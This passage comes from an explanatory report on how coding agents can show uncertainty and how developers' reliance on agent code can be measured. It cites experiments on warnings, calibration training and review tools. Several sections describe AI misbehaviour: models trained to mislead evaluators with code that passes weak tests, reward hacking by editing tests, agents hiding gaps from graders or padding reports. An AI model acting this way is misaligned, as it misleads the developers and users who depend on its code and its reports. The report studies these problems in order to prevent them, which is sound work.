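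Lowering trust in all agent code could send developers back to forums. In the existing comparisons, AI code had about as many security faults per line as forum code, so a developer who stops using the agent may copy code that is just as unsafe.

The experiments mostly favour the second proposal, although none of them tested it on developers approving a current agent's finished code.

### What the developer can't see

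A coding agent's log records which commands it ran, which files it opened and which tests it skipped. The developer may see only a summary, and a summary can mislead without containing a false statement. Both tests of the balance lookup did pass, but a developer who read that could easily assume the agent had tried a hostile input.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models rules out creating false impressions through selective framing or statements that are only technically true. It also calls for Claude to be honest about what it did and did not do, as a good professional would be. It permits people to rely on Claude for programming they can't do themselves, if they would endorse that reliance on reflection.

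OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, tells models to express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does. It ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right one, and a confident wrong answer last. Both documents therefore support the second proposal better than the first, since a model that hedged everything would not convey how sure it was.

Comments in generated code can affect whether people accept it. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, asked programmers for code that finds the most common pair of letters in a text and breaks ties alphabetically. One participant chose a suggestion largely because its comments described this tie-breaking. The code did not actually break ties alphabetically, and the participant submitted it without noticing.

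Reviewers could use more help separating agents' claims about their code from evidence. Rahman and colleagues recommend that review tools distinguish an agent's claims from what a person has validated, and show which doubts remain.

### A general warning and a specific one

Suppose an agent adds a login check to a website. When customers log in, they receive a token, a string of characters that the browser sends with every request to prove who they are. The token should stop working after an hour. If the code ignores this limit, a stolen token will work indefinitely, and customers won't notice anything wrong.

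The agent could end its summary with either of these sentences:

- "AI-generated code may contain mistakes, so please review it carefully."
- "I did not test the path where the token has expired."

The first sentence is true of every change the agent makes, so the developer still has to choose between reviewing the whole change and taking the risk.

The developer can act on the second sentence. They can create a token that expired an hour ago and check whether the site refuses it, ask the agent to write that test, or hold the change back until someone has run it. They can also decide that a prototype with no real users doesn't need the test. Any of these may take only a few minutes, so the developer is more likely to find it worthwhile than a full review.

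An agent should usually run the test instead of admitting that it didn't. The admission is most useful when the agent can't run the test, for example because the tokens come from a company login service that it has no permission to use.

A more serious weakness is that an agent can mention only the gaps it has recognised. An agent that considered what happens when a customer's name contains a quotation mark would probably have written a safe balance lookup. If it didn't consider this, its lookup will be unsafe and it won't mention the fault in its summary. A developer who is used to specific warnings may then assume that code without them has no gaps.

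An agent's stated confidence is of limited use to a developer. The developer can check a statement like "I did not run this test" against the log, but the reliability of "I am 90% sure this is secure" depends on how well the model has been trained to judge its own work.

### Reasons to say less

Even accurate warnings have drawbacks. A developer who sees ten a day may stop reading them, as Anthropic's testers seemed to do with permission requests. Warnings can also make people reject good work. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, impersonal expressions of doubt made people less likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong.

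Developers are also adults who may choose their own risks, and someone building a game for friends may reasonably prefer speed to security. This is a strong objection to an agent that makes everyone wait or answer questions. It is a weaker objection to an agent that states what it left untested, because the developer can read that statement and carry on. It is also weaker when other people bear the risk, so a company may reasonably require checks that an individual developer would skip.

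How much weight these costs deserve depends on how people respond to particular designs, which researchers have tested mostly outside programming.

### Reminders and warnings

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) provides the best evidence for a general disclaimer. The researchers recruited 400 people online and gave each two logic questions from the American law-school entrance test. Participants answered on their own, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The advice was right about half the time.

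One group saw the plain advice. A second group also saw a fixed reminder to verify the information, because the model might not have all the details of their situation. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words the model had given a low probability. The fourth group saw an argument that implied an answer without stating it.

The table covers cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the advice. The last two columns, calculated from the published rates, show how often people would choose correctly between their own answer and the advice if the advice were right in 50% or 80% of these cases.

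| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Right choice, advice 50% right | Right choice, advice 80% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 55% | 62% |
| Fixed reminder | 71% | 44% | 64% | 68% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 57% | 54% |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 61% | 59% |

Highlighting and implied answers reduced overreliance the most. People also followed less of the right advice with these designs, but that drop could be due to chance. If it is real, both designs would do more harm than good with a model that is usually right, so a design that suits a poor model could become harmful as the model improves.

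The reminder seems to have avoided this problem, but the evidence is thin. The researchers measured how well people told right advice from wrong in 12 comparisons, across two tasks and several definitions of reliance. Only this result was statistically significant (p = 0.04). In the other task, estimating the number of objects in a picture, no design clearly helped. It is also odd that a reminder to verify would make people follow more of the right advice, so part of the result may be luck.

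Each participant saw the reminder only four times, whereas a developer who sees it after every change could stop noticing it within a week. The researchers warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore unfounded warnings, and suggest that designers might show reminders only when errors are especially likely.

A warning about specific code did better in one experiment, but only in combination with other measures. In *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful! Deep Learning Security Nudges Towards Stronger Cryptography* (Fischer, Xiao and colleagues, 2019), 27 people, mostly students, solved five encryption tasks using Stack Overflow. Sixteen of them used a modified version of the site that marked insecure code, explained the problem and recommended safer examples. If they copied marked code anyway, the site showed a reminder.

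These participants produced more secure solutions overall than the group that saw the ordinary site, and their code worked about as often. In the task of creating an encryption key, 85% of their solutions were secure, compared with 40% of the other group's. In the task of making a program accept only one server's certificate, the figures were 77% and 33%.

The warnings alone did not stop people from copying insecure code. Both groups copied about 27 insecure snippets for every 100 secure ones, but people who saw the reminder more often discarded the insecure code afterwards and looked for something else. Fischer and colleagues think the reminder was probably responsible, but they did not test it separately. The site's lists of recommended examples got only 22 clicks.

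People can easily ignore even a specific warning. When the task was to choose a secure version of the connection protocol, only 38% of solutions in the warned group were secure, and every insecure one came from code that the site had clearly marked.

The site's recommendations also misled some people. In another task, four insecure solutions used code that the site had wrongly recommended as safe, and others combined pieces of safe code in an unsafe way. An agent that labels part of its work as secure could cause the same mistakes.

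For agents, the timing may matter as much as the wording. The sentence about the expired token might have more effect beside the merge button than in a summary the developer read an hour earlier. The forum experiment also suggests that a tool should warn about unsafe code wherever it came from. A scanner in the developer's editor could check pasted snippets and agents' changes the same way.

### Marks on doubtful code

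Instead of writing a warning, an agent could highlight the lines most likely to be wrong. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* that this helps only if the highlights are in the right places. Thirty programmers at a large technology company each repaired three faulty pieces of AI code, with up to ten minutes for each. One piece had no highlights, another highlighted code to which the model had assigned a low probability, and the third highlighted code that programmers were likely to edit.

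| | No marks | Low model probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Usefulness of the marks, out of 7 | does not apply | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers were faster with the likely-edit marks than with the probability marks. They were also faster with these marks than with no marks, but that difference was less certain (p = 0.07), and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit probably hid part of the effect, because most people without marks ran out of time.

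The model's probabilities were a poor guide because they can be low for harmless choices and very high for mistakes. When a model names a variable, for example, it may have a dozen good options, so each gets a low probability. In one task, marks based on these probabilities missed a wrong function name and several commands that don't exist in Python. One programmer found so many marks that "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

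The researchers chose where to put the likely-edit marks by first asking other programmers to repair the same code and recording what they changed. An agent marking its own code would not have those repairs to work from. The experiment therefore shows that well-placed marks can save time, but not that a tool can place them well in new code. The researchers suggest that a tool could learn to do so from large records of programmers' edits.

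There was little sign that marks made people neglect the code around them. By a rough calculation from the published rates, programmers left about 87% of the unmarked code unchanged whether or not the likely edits were marked. In one task, though, deleting the single marked character passed every test but left a rarer fault in place. Three of the nine programmers with that mark submitted this incomplete repair, compared with two of the 11 who had no marks. These numbers are too small to show whether the mark misled anyone.

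Programmers wanted more than highlighting. One said that a highlight did not show whether to delete the code or add to it. They also generally disliked a mock-up that gave a single confidence score for all of the code. One saw little difference between 80% and 90%, and another pointed out that anything below 100% would still need debugging. These comments suggest that programmers would prefer the sentence about the expired token to a score, since it shows where to look and what is missing.

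### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people think before they can accept a machine's answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists or have to consider another diagnosis before settling on one.

The best-known test with AI is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), which analysed the choices of 199 people recruited online. They looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to see it, or make their own decision first, which they could then change. The researchers grouped these last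 three designs together for their main analysis and later found no significant differences between them.

| Share of answers naming the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forced to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| When the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The middle row is calculated from the other two, and the people without AI answered the same questions without seeing any suggestion.

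When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs reduced the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%. But the designs did not improve results overall, apparently because people also used good suggestions slightly less. People rated the systems with forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. Those who said they enjoyed demanding thought gained the most, but they liked these systems less than the simpler ones.

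These figures allow a rough estimate of when a pause is worthwhile. The forcing designs added 19 points when the AI was wrong and took away about 5 when it was right. If both kinds of error matter equally, the designs help only when the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If following a wrong suggestion is ten times as harmful as missing a good one, they help at any error rate above about 2.6%. The 5-point loss could be chance, the estimate ignores the time people spend waiting, and choosing ingredients is very different from reviewing code. Still, the calculation shows why a pause could make sense before a change to the login page but not before a change to a date format.

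The developer could also use a pause to write down what should happen when a token expires, before seeing the agent's change to the login check. They could then compare the code with what they wrote, and might think of a case the agent had overlooked. There is no direct evidence that this works better than just waiting, since the meal experiment found no clear difference between deciding first and waiting.

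### Making checks easier

Tool designers can also reduce the work of checking code instead of asking developers to be more careful. Ferdowsi and colleagues gave eight programmers an editor that ran AI suggestions automatically and showed each variable's value beside the code. Nine others could run the code themselves and print its results.

In two tasks, the nine people without the display failed six times to judge the suggestions correctly. They accepted a wrong answer in three cases, and in the other three they ran out of time before working out which suggestions were sound. Nobody with the display failed in either way. The difference was not statistically significant in either task (p = 0.21), so the result is promising but weak.

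The display apparently added little time or effort. The groups did not differ significantly in how long they took, and people with the display found one of the tasks less demanding and less frustrating. In principle, such a tool could reduce both overreliance and underreliance, which a general warning is unlikely to do.

But a display like this shows only what happens with the inputs someone tries. If a developer never tries an expired token, the login check will appear to work. With the agent's sentence, the developer would know to try one, and the display would make the test quick. Ferdowsi and colleagues also note that live displays work best with small, self-contained programs, so they may be less helpful for an agent's changes to a large project.

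Waypoint, a planning tool that Felder and colleagues built after their interviews, makes an agent show more of its uncertainty before it writes code. The agent must list its important assumptions and say what supports each one, such as a file in the project or a check it will run later. It must also name the sources it could not reach. The developer can reject an assumption, comment on it, or add a test that the finished code must pass.

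Sixteen developers each planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or Codex. Agents then carried out all 32 plans without help.

| | Ordinary planning | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing and revising the plan, in minutes | 8.2 | 18.0 |
| Requests for tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Trust in the tool, out of 5 | 3.25 | 3.81 |
| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan alone, out of 5 | 3.38 | 3.88 |
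| Developers' accepted requests that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Writing the code, in minutes | 15.0 | 21.7 |
| Cost of writing the code | $3.29 | $4.15 |

Developers trusted Waypoint more, even though it showed them more of the agent's assumptions. Being open about uncertainty therefore does not necessarily lower trust. Part of the increase may have been deserved, since the agents followed more of the developers' requests, but the two sets of requests differed, so the counts are only roughly comparable.

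Part of the increase could also have been unwarranted. Developers did no better on a short quiz about the plan and the project, and they never saw the finished code. Felder and colleagues did not place known faults in the plans, so the experiment can't show whether Waypoint helped anyone catch a mistake.

All 32 results passed the researchers' tests of the requested features, but one was clearly unfinished. After ordinary planning, an agent had finished the server code and stopped, without making the planned changes to the website and mobile app. A report that all the tests had passed would have been accurate but badly misleading unless it also listed what was missing.

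Fourteen of the 16 participants said that Waypoint made them more confident about large or risky changes. The extra ten minutes it takes would be too much for a small repair. One participant said they would use Waypoint for a new feature and the faster ordinary mode for a small bug.

### Choosing when to ask

Developers seem to want an agent to consult them some of the time. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 engineers who used coding agents. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at important milestones, and two wanted this only when something risky or unexpected happened. The engineers' most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that get through review.

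Hedwig is a coding agent that learns when to ask the developer for permission. It scores each action by features such as the size of the change, whether it affects security and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. It carries out some actions silently, lists others in a summary and asks permission before the rest.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two simulated developers, one cautious and one permissive, but not on real users. A separate AI model judged which of 11 edits each developer would want to approve. For the cautious developer, Hedwig asked for approval six times, including for all four edits that the judge considered necessary to ask about. Claude Code, following written instructions from the same simulated developer, asked about only two of the four. For the permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none.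 Each result comes from a single run, and Hedwig had 20 simulated decisions to learn from before it started.

Learning from approvals could make habituation worse. If a developer approves several changes without reading them, an agent may learn to ask less often, and the developer will see even fewer of its changes. Hedwig also records how carefully the developer reviews, but nobody has shown that it can distinguish considered approvals from habitual ones. A safer design would relax its checks only when later tests showed that the approved code was sound.

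For some risks, a fixed limit is better than a question to the developer, because it still works when the developer is tired or has stopped reading warnings. The agent may also fail to ask, as Claude Code did on two edits despite explicit instructions to do so. Hedwig can turn a rule such as "never write to the production settings" into a restriction that its software enforces whatever the model does. A project can also block any change to the login code from being merged unless a test shows that expired tokens are rejected.

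Restrictions and tests protect only against dangers that someone has foreseen. For example, a restriction on the production settings will not stop an agent from writing an unsafe query in a file it is allowed to edit. If the agent notices a danger that no test or restriction covers, it should say so. Someone can then write the missing test so that later changes don't need the same warning.

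## Training agents to show where their code may be wrong

Whether an agent mentions a code path it didn't test depends partly on what its developers rewarded during training. One widely used method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and the developers train a second model to predict the ratings, then adjust the first model to earn higher predicted ratings. Raters won't mark an answer down for a fault they can't see, but they may do so if the answer points the fault out.

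### Code that passes the evaluator's own tests

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether such training makes faulty programs harder to spot. They had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they used test results instead. Because evaluators in a pilot had often judged a program by writing two or three simple tests, the researchers rewarded a small code model whenever its program passed the two simplest of the roughly 34 tests that came with each problem. Ten students then judged programs the model had written before and after the training. They could run each program and had up to ten minutes to judge it.

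| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgements, all programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Faulty programs that students approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The second row covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong. Overall approval rose by 14 percentage points, although the share of correct programs barely changed. Students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the rise was not due to laziness. But the trained model's faulty programs could pass every test a student wrote, while the original model's typically failed the first one. The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read, so students depended more on their tests.

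The experiment was small, and the rise in students' errors was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). The experiment is also indirect evidence about training on people's approval, because the reward for code came from tests. The researchers did train on predicted human preferences in a parallel experiment on reading comprehension, and evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose from 47% to 70%.

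The balance lookup shows how this could happen without any intent to mislead. If the reward depends only on tests that look up one customer who exists and one who does not, the unsafe query gets the same reward as the parameterized one.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for writing programs that passed all the tests, it wrote more correct programs, and its incorrect ones misled people far less often. Rewarding correctness is now the standard way to train models to reason. But *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that this encourages guessing, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance gets no more than a mistake. The paper cites several studies in which models became overconfident after reinforcement learning.

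Current models may still learn to produce whatever their graders rate highly. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly". This is one person's impression, and he did not measure it.

### Why a squared penalty rewards honesty

A model has calibrated confidence if its stated probability of being right matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the changes it gives a 70% chance of working should work. Developers can encourage this by asking the model for a probability and penalising it by the square of the difference between that probability and the result, counted as 1 if the change works and 0 if it doesn't.

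Suppose the code is right with probability p and the model states q. If the code turns out right, the penalty is (1 − q)². If it turns out wrong, the penalty is q². The expected penalty is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first part is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. The last part does not depend on what the model states, so the model does best by stating the true probability. Statisticians call this penalty the Brier score.

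To show why squaring the error matters, the table compares the expected penalty with and without squaring for code that has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated probability | Squared penalty | Unsquared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With the unsquared penalty, the model would do best by claiming to be certain.

### Adding the penalty to the reward

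Damani and colleagues gave a model 1 point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, then subtracted a penalty equal to the squared difference between its stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Giving an answer that was sure to be wrong and stating 0% would avoid the penalty but score no points. A model that correctly states its probability p of being right scores p − p(1 − p) = p² points on average, so it gains by finding better answers.

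Some other penalties that reward honesty would fail here, including a common one based on logarithms that grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Under it, a model with a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points even if it stated its confidence honestly. It would score higher by writing code that was certain to fail and saying so.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that required combining facts from two paragraphs. They sometimes removed one or both paragraphs so that the model had good reason to be unsure.

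| | Before training | Correctness reward only | Correctness reward and squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Right answers on other kinds of question | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on other kinds of question | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Researchers calculate calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gaps between that confidence and the share of answers that were right. With the correctness reward alone, the model was right 63% of the time and its calibration error was 0.37, which suggests that its stated confidence was near 100% on almost every answer. Adding the penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar kinds of question, with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar kinds, the model's confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points. In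 a separate experiment on mathematics, the penalty reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

A model can have a small calibration error and still be unable to tell its good answers from its bad ones. A model that was right 62% of the time and stated 62% confidence for every answer would have no calibration error, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check. Its average squared penalty would be about 0.235, and the trained model's was 0.21, only about a tenth lower.

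The squared penalty discourages such uniform hedging, but sometimes only slightly. Take the agent whose date format changes are safe 99% of the time and whose login page changes are safe 80% of the time. If it makes equal numbers of each and always states the average, 89.5%, its expected penalty is 0.094. If it states the true probability for each kind, the penalty falls to 0.085. Having separate probabilities is very important to a developer deciding which change to review, but the 0.009 reduction in penalty is a small training signal. Designers could strengthen it by including more risky changes in training or giving them more weight.

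None of the test sets that Damani and colleagues list involves writing code. *RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts a squared penalty from a correctness reward, to improve calibration without giving up much accuracy. In principle, developers could use the same reward for code, with test results determining correctness. But the model would then learn to predict whether its code passes the tests, so an agent could honestly state 99% confidence in the unsafe balance lookup if the training tests never included a hostile input.

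### Confidence in code

*Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) measured how well older models, including GPT-3.5, judged their own code. The models completed lines, wrote functions and repaired bugs. Calibration errors ranged from 0.09 to 0.73, depending on the task, the model and how the researchers measured confidence.

One measure was the average probability the model assigned to the tokens (words or pieces of words) it wrote. Only 52% of completed lines with an average above 90% passed their tests, so a team that approved all such lines with little review would have accepted faulty code nearly half the time.

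The average token probability is a poor estimate of the probability that code works. If a line has 20 tokens and each has a probability of 91%, the probability of the whole line is only about 15%. That 15% is the chance of writing exactly this line, and many other lines might work equally well.

Spiess and colleagues found that rescaling scores generally helped. In the simplest form, if code scored at about 90% has proved correct 52% of the time, the tool shows 52% instead. Rescaling this way requires similar code that someone has already tested. Lines with the same original score also get the same new score, so the new scores can't show which of those lines are faulty.

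Asking the model to review its own code produced inconsistent results. For completed lines, though, GPT-3.5 improved when the researchers first showed it similar examples. Its squared penalty had been no better than if it had always stated the average success rate, and the examples brought it 15% below that baseline. This is a respectable improvement, since the German weather service considers 5% the minimum for a good forecast, but it would still leave a developer with a lot of checking.

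Later work is closer to what agents do. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) studies changes to existing code. It notes that in earlier research, simple rescaling was good enough for most tasks but not for repairing programs. That exception matters because agents spend much of their time changing existing code. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) concerns confidence in particular parts of the code.

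Security has to be measured separately. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) points out that most earlier work compared confidence with general accuracy or with whether code functioned. The unsafe lookup functions, so a model could be perfectly calibrated by those measures and still give no warning of the fault. An agent would need to state one probability that its code works and another that it is secure, and its developers would need security checks to score the second.

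### How often leading models guess

Leading models differ widely in how often they decline to answer instead of guessing. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions, some of them about software engineering. The original test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines a model's hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. This is in effect a guess rate, since it shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined.

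In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

A model with a high rate does not necessarily give many wrong answers. The next table is calculated from the firm's published rates and scores, and its rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

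| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Guess rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% | 13% |

Fable 5.2 guesses at a higher rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it can answer more questions correctly. Argon's answers are the most reliable, but it fully answers only half of the questions. A model that refused every question would have a guess rate of zero, so the rate is useful only alongside the number of right answers.

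Guessing rates can change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's guessing rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. The guessing rate rose again with GPT-6.2. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed 11% of the time at high effort but 4% at medium. These differences suggest that developers have considerable control over guessing, though not that they have used it deliberately.

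The test covers factual questions, not code that a model has written. A model that readily expresses uncertainty about a historical date may still be overconfident about its database query. An agent can also look up a fact about a library or run its code, so it has better options than guessing or refusing.

### Reports of shortcuts and failures

An agent can also tell the developer what it did, which does not require it to estimate a probability. During training, the agent could write a separate report after each task, listing the tests it ran, the instructions it did not follow and any shortcuts it took. A grader would compare the report with the log and the finished code, and reward the agent for the report's accuracy.

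The grader should not reduce the reward for the code because of what the agent admits. Suppose an agent gets a failing test to pass by changing the test, and earns 1 point because every test now passes. An accurate report earns another half point. If the agent loses the first point by admitting the change, it does better by not mentioning it, unless the grader is likely to find out. If the agent keeps the first point either way, it gains the extra half point by admitting the change.

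In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to report its own failings in what they called confessions. The model often admitted to failings it had left out of its main answer, though the training improved this only modestly. Their tests included reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a check without doing the task properly, as when a coding agent changes a test so that its code passes.

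Protecting the reward for the code means that training continues to reward the shortcut, so developers have to discourage the shortcut separately, for example by preventing the agent from editing the tests.

Training can also teach an agent to conceal whatever the grader misses. If the grader checks which commands the agent ran but never reads the code, an agent that admits only to skipped commands will get full marks. If the grader rewards the number of admissions, the agent can fill its report with harmless ones. For example, it might report that it did not test the login page in a ten-year-old browser but leave out the expired token.

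Developers could check whether an agent reports gaps in its testing by creating gaps on purpose. For example, they could cut off the agent's access to the login service, so that it cannot test an expired token, and reward it only if its report names that gap. They would also need tasks with no important gap, in which the agent loses points for inventing one.

### Written principles

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec already call for honesty about uncertainty, and developers can train models to follow such principles. In one form of what Anthropic calls character training, a model writes several answers to a request, judges which best fits a written principle, and learns to prefer answers like that one. For a coding agent, the principle might be "Name any important code path you did not test."

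Using a judge to compare the agent's summaries could cover situations that nobody has written a test for, but the result depends on what the judge is given. A judge that reads only the summaries may rate the most modest-sounding one highest, and so train the agent to end every change with "please review this carefully". A judge that also has the log can check which summaries mention the skipped test. Even then, a judge that is a copy of the agent may miss the same fault in the code that the agent missed.

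Written principles are already in use, but neither company's document reports how often its coding agent names the code paths it did not test. Researchers could test whether a principle works by training two copies of an agent, one with the principle and one without, and comparing how they summarize changes that have known gaps.

### Rewarding the user's decision

Developers could also reward an agent when the user approves sound code, or rejects or repairs faulty code. This can favour very different behaviour from rewarding acceptance. If an agent makes 100 changes, 20 of them faulty, and the user approves them all, the agent would be rewarded for all 100 under an acceptance reward but only for the 80 sound ones under this one.

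| | Confident summaries | Specific doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Sound changes approved | 80 | 76 |
| Faulty changes approved | 20 | 5 |
| Total approved | 100 | 81 |
| Right decisions | 80 | 91 |

Rewarding an agent when developers make the right decision about its code, rather than whenever they accept it, favours specific doubts over confident summaries. Designers could also subtract points for the time developers spend on review, so that the agent does not request a full review of every small change. They could give more weight to more harmful faults.

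For coding agents, this seems to be only a proposal so far. It would be expensive, because someone has to find out which changes were sound. If developers treat every change that causes no complaint as sound, they will reward the agent for getting unsafe changes approved. Training would probably also need simulated users, since real people cannot review millions of changes, and an agent might learn to influence them in ways that do not work on real people.

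Rewarding only the decision can also make an agent less honest. Suppose a change is 70% likely to be sound. The developer ought to check it, but is so used to warnings that they check only when the agent states a probability below 50%. The agent will get a higher reward by stating 40%. That improves the decision, but once the developer notices that most changes marked 40% are sound, they may discount the agent's warnings even further. Adding the squared penalty would discourage the exaggeration, because stating 40% instead of 70% adds (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09 to the expected penalty. The penalty must have enough weight for this increase to exceed what the agent gains by exaggerating.

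## Measuring whether trust matches the code

An agent's designers have to know which code was sound to reward the agent when users make the right decisions about that code. Researchers need the same information to tell whether developers trust code as much as it deserves. Neither questionnaires nor acceptance rates provide it.

### What ratings and acceptance rates leave out

People's reports of how much they rely on an AI only partly predict their behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but their ratings explained only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

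Developers also can't report faults that nobody has found. In a survey of 116 people for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 25% said they read every line of AI code thoroughly before running it, and 99% said they had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. The survey doesn't show how often this happened, and developers might well say the same about code from forums.

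Acceptance rates measure behaviour, but they depend on much besides trust. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) analysed 66,329 interactions at a large technology company. Accepted suggestions tended to come after shorter stretches of code and in older versions of the editor, although an editor's age gives developers no reason to trust its suggestions.

Careful and careless developers can also have the same acceptance rate, as the approvals of Claude Code's permission requests illustrated.

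### Measures that use known faults

Researchers who know which code is faulty can measure overreliance as the share of faulty code that people accept, and underreliance as the share of sound code that people reject.

These shares have a weakness when people could have reached the answer without the AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that agreeing with an AI is not necessarily relying on it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards. They then calculate two scores:

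- **Relative AI reliance.** Among cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, this is the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance.** Among cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, this is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose someone answers 80 questions, 60 of them correctly, and then gets correct AI advice on all 80. They keep their 60 correct answers and switch to the right answer on 5 of the other 20. They end up agreeing with 81% of the advice, but their relative AI reliance is only 25%.

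Schemmer and colleagues tested the scores on 199 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine. The AI's advice was wrong for half the reviews. One group also saw which words had influenced the AI.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 30% | 39% |
| Relative self-reliance | 72% | 69% |
| Trust in the AI, out of 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

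People who saw the highlighted words switched to correct advice more often (p = 0.05), although they rated their trust about the same. A questionnaire alone would not have detected the change. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that these people did not simply follow more advice, right or wrong, because their self-reliance did not fall significantly. This evidence is weak because a rough 95% interval for the change in self-reliance runs from a 10-point fall to a 5-point rise.

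*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found that 20 of the 22 studies it reviewed asked participants to make their own decision first. But a developer who asks an agent for a change usually has no answer of their own to compare with the agent's, and making them write one first could change how they review. The two simpler error rates are more practical for measuring how developers approve code.

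### Willingness and skill

Suppose researchers measure those error rates for both sources and get the invented results in the first two rows below.

| | Agent-proposed code | Copied code |
|---|---|---|
| Sound code accepted | 95% | 80% |
| Faulty code accepted | 60% | 30% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.95 | −0.16 |

The users are no worse at judging code from an agent than code from a forum, even though they accept faulty code twice as often when it comes from an agent. This finding comes from an analysis using signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty.

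Signal detection theory assumes that each piece of code gives the user an impression of how sound it is. Sound code makes a better impression on average than faulty code, but the two sets of impressions overlap, and the user accepts any code whose impression is above some threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, so it measures how well the user can tell sound code from faulty code. The criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. A negative criterion means that the user leans towards accepting code.

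The formulas below are the ones that *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to language models deciding when to act. Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, S is the share of sound code accepted and F is the share of faulty code accepted:

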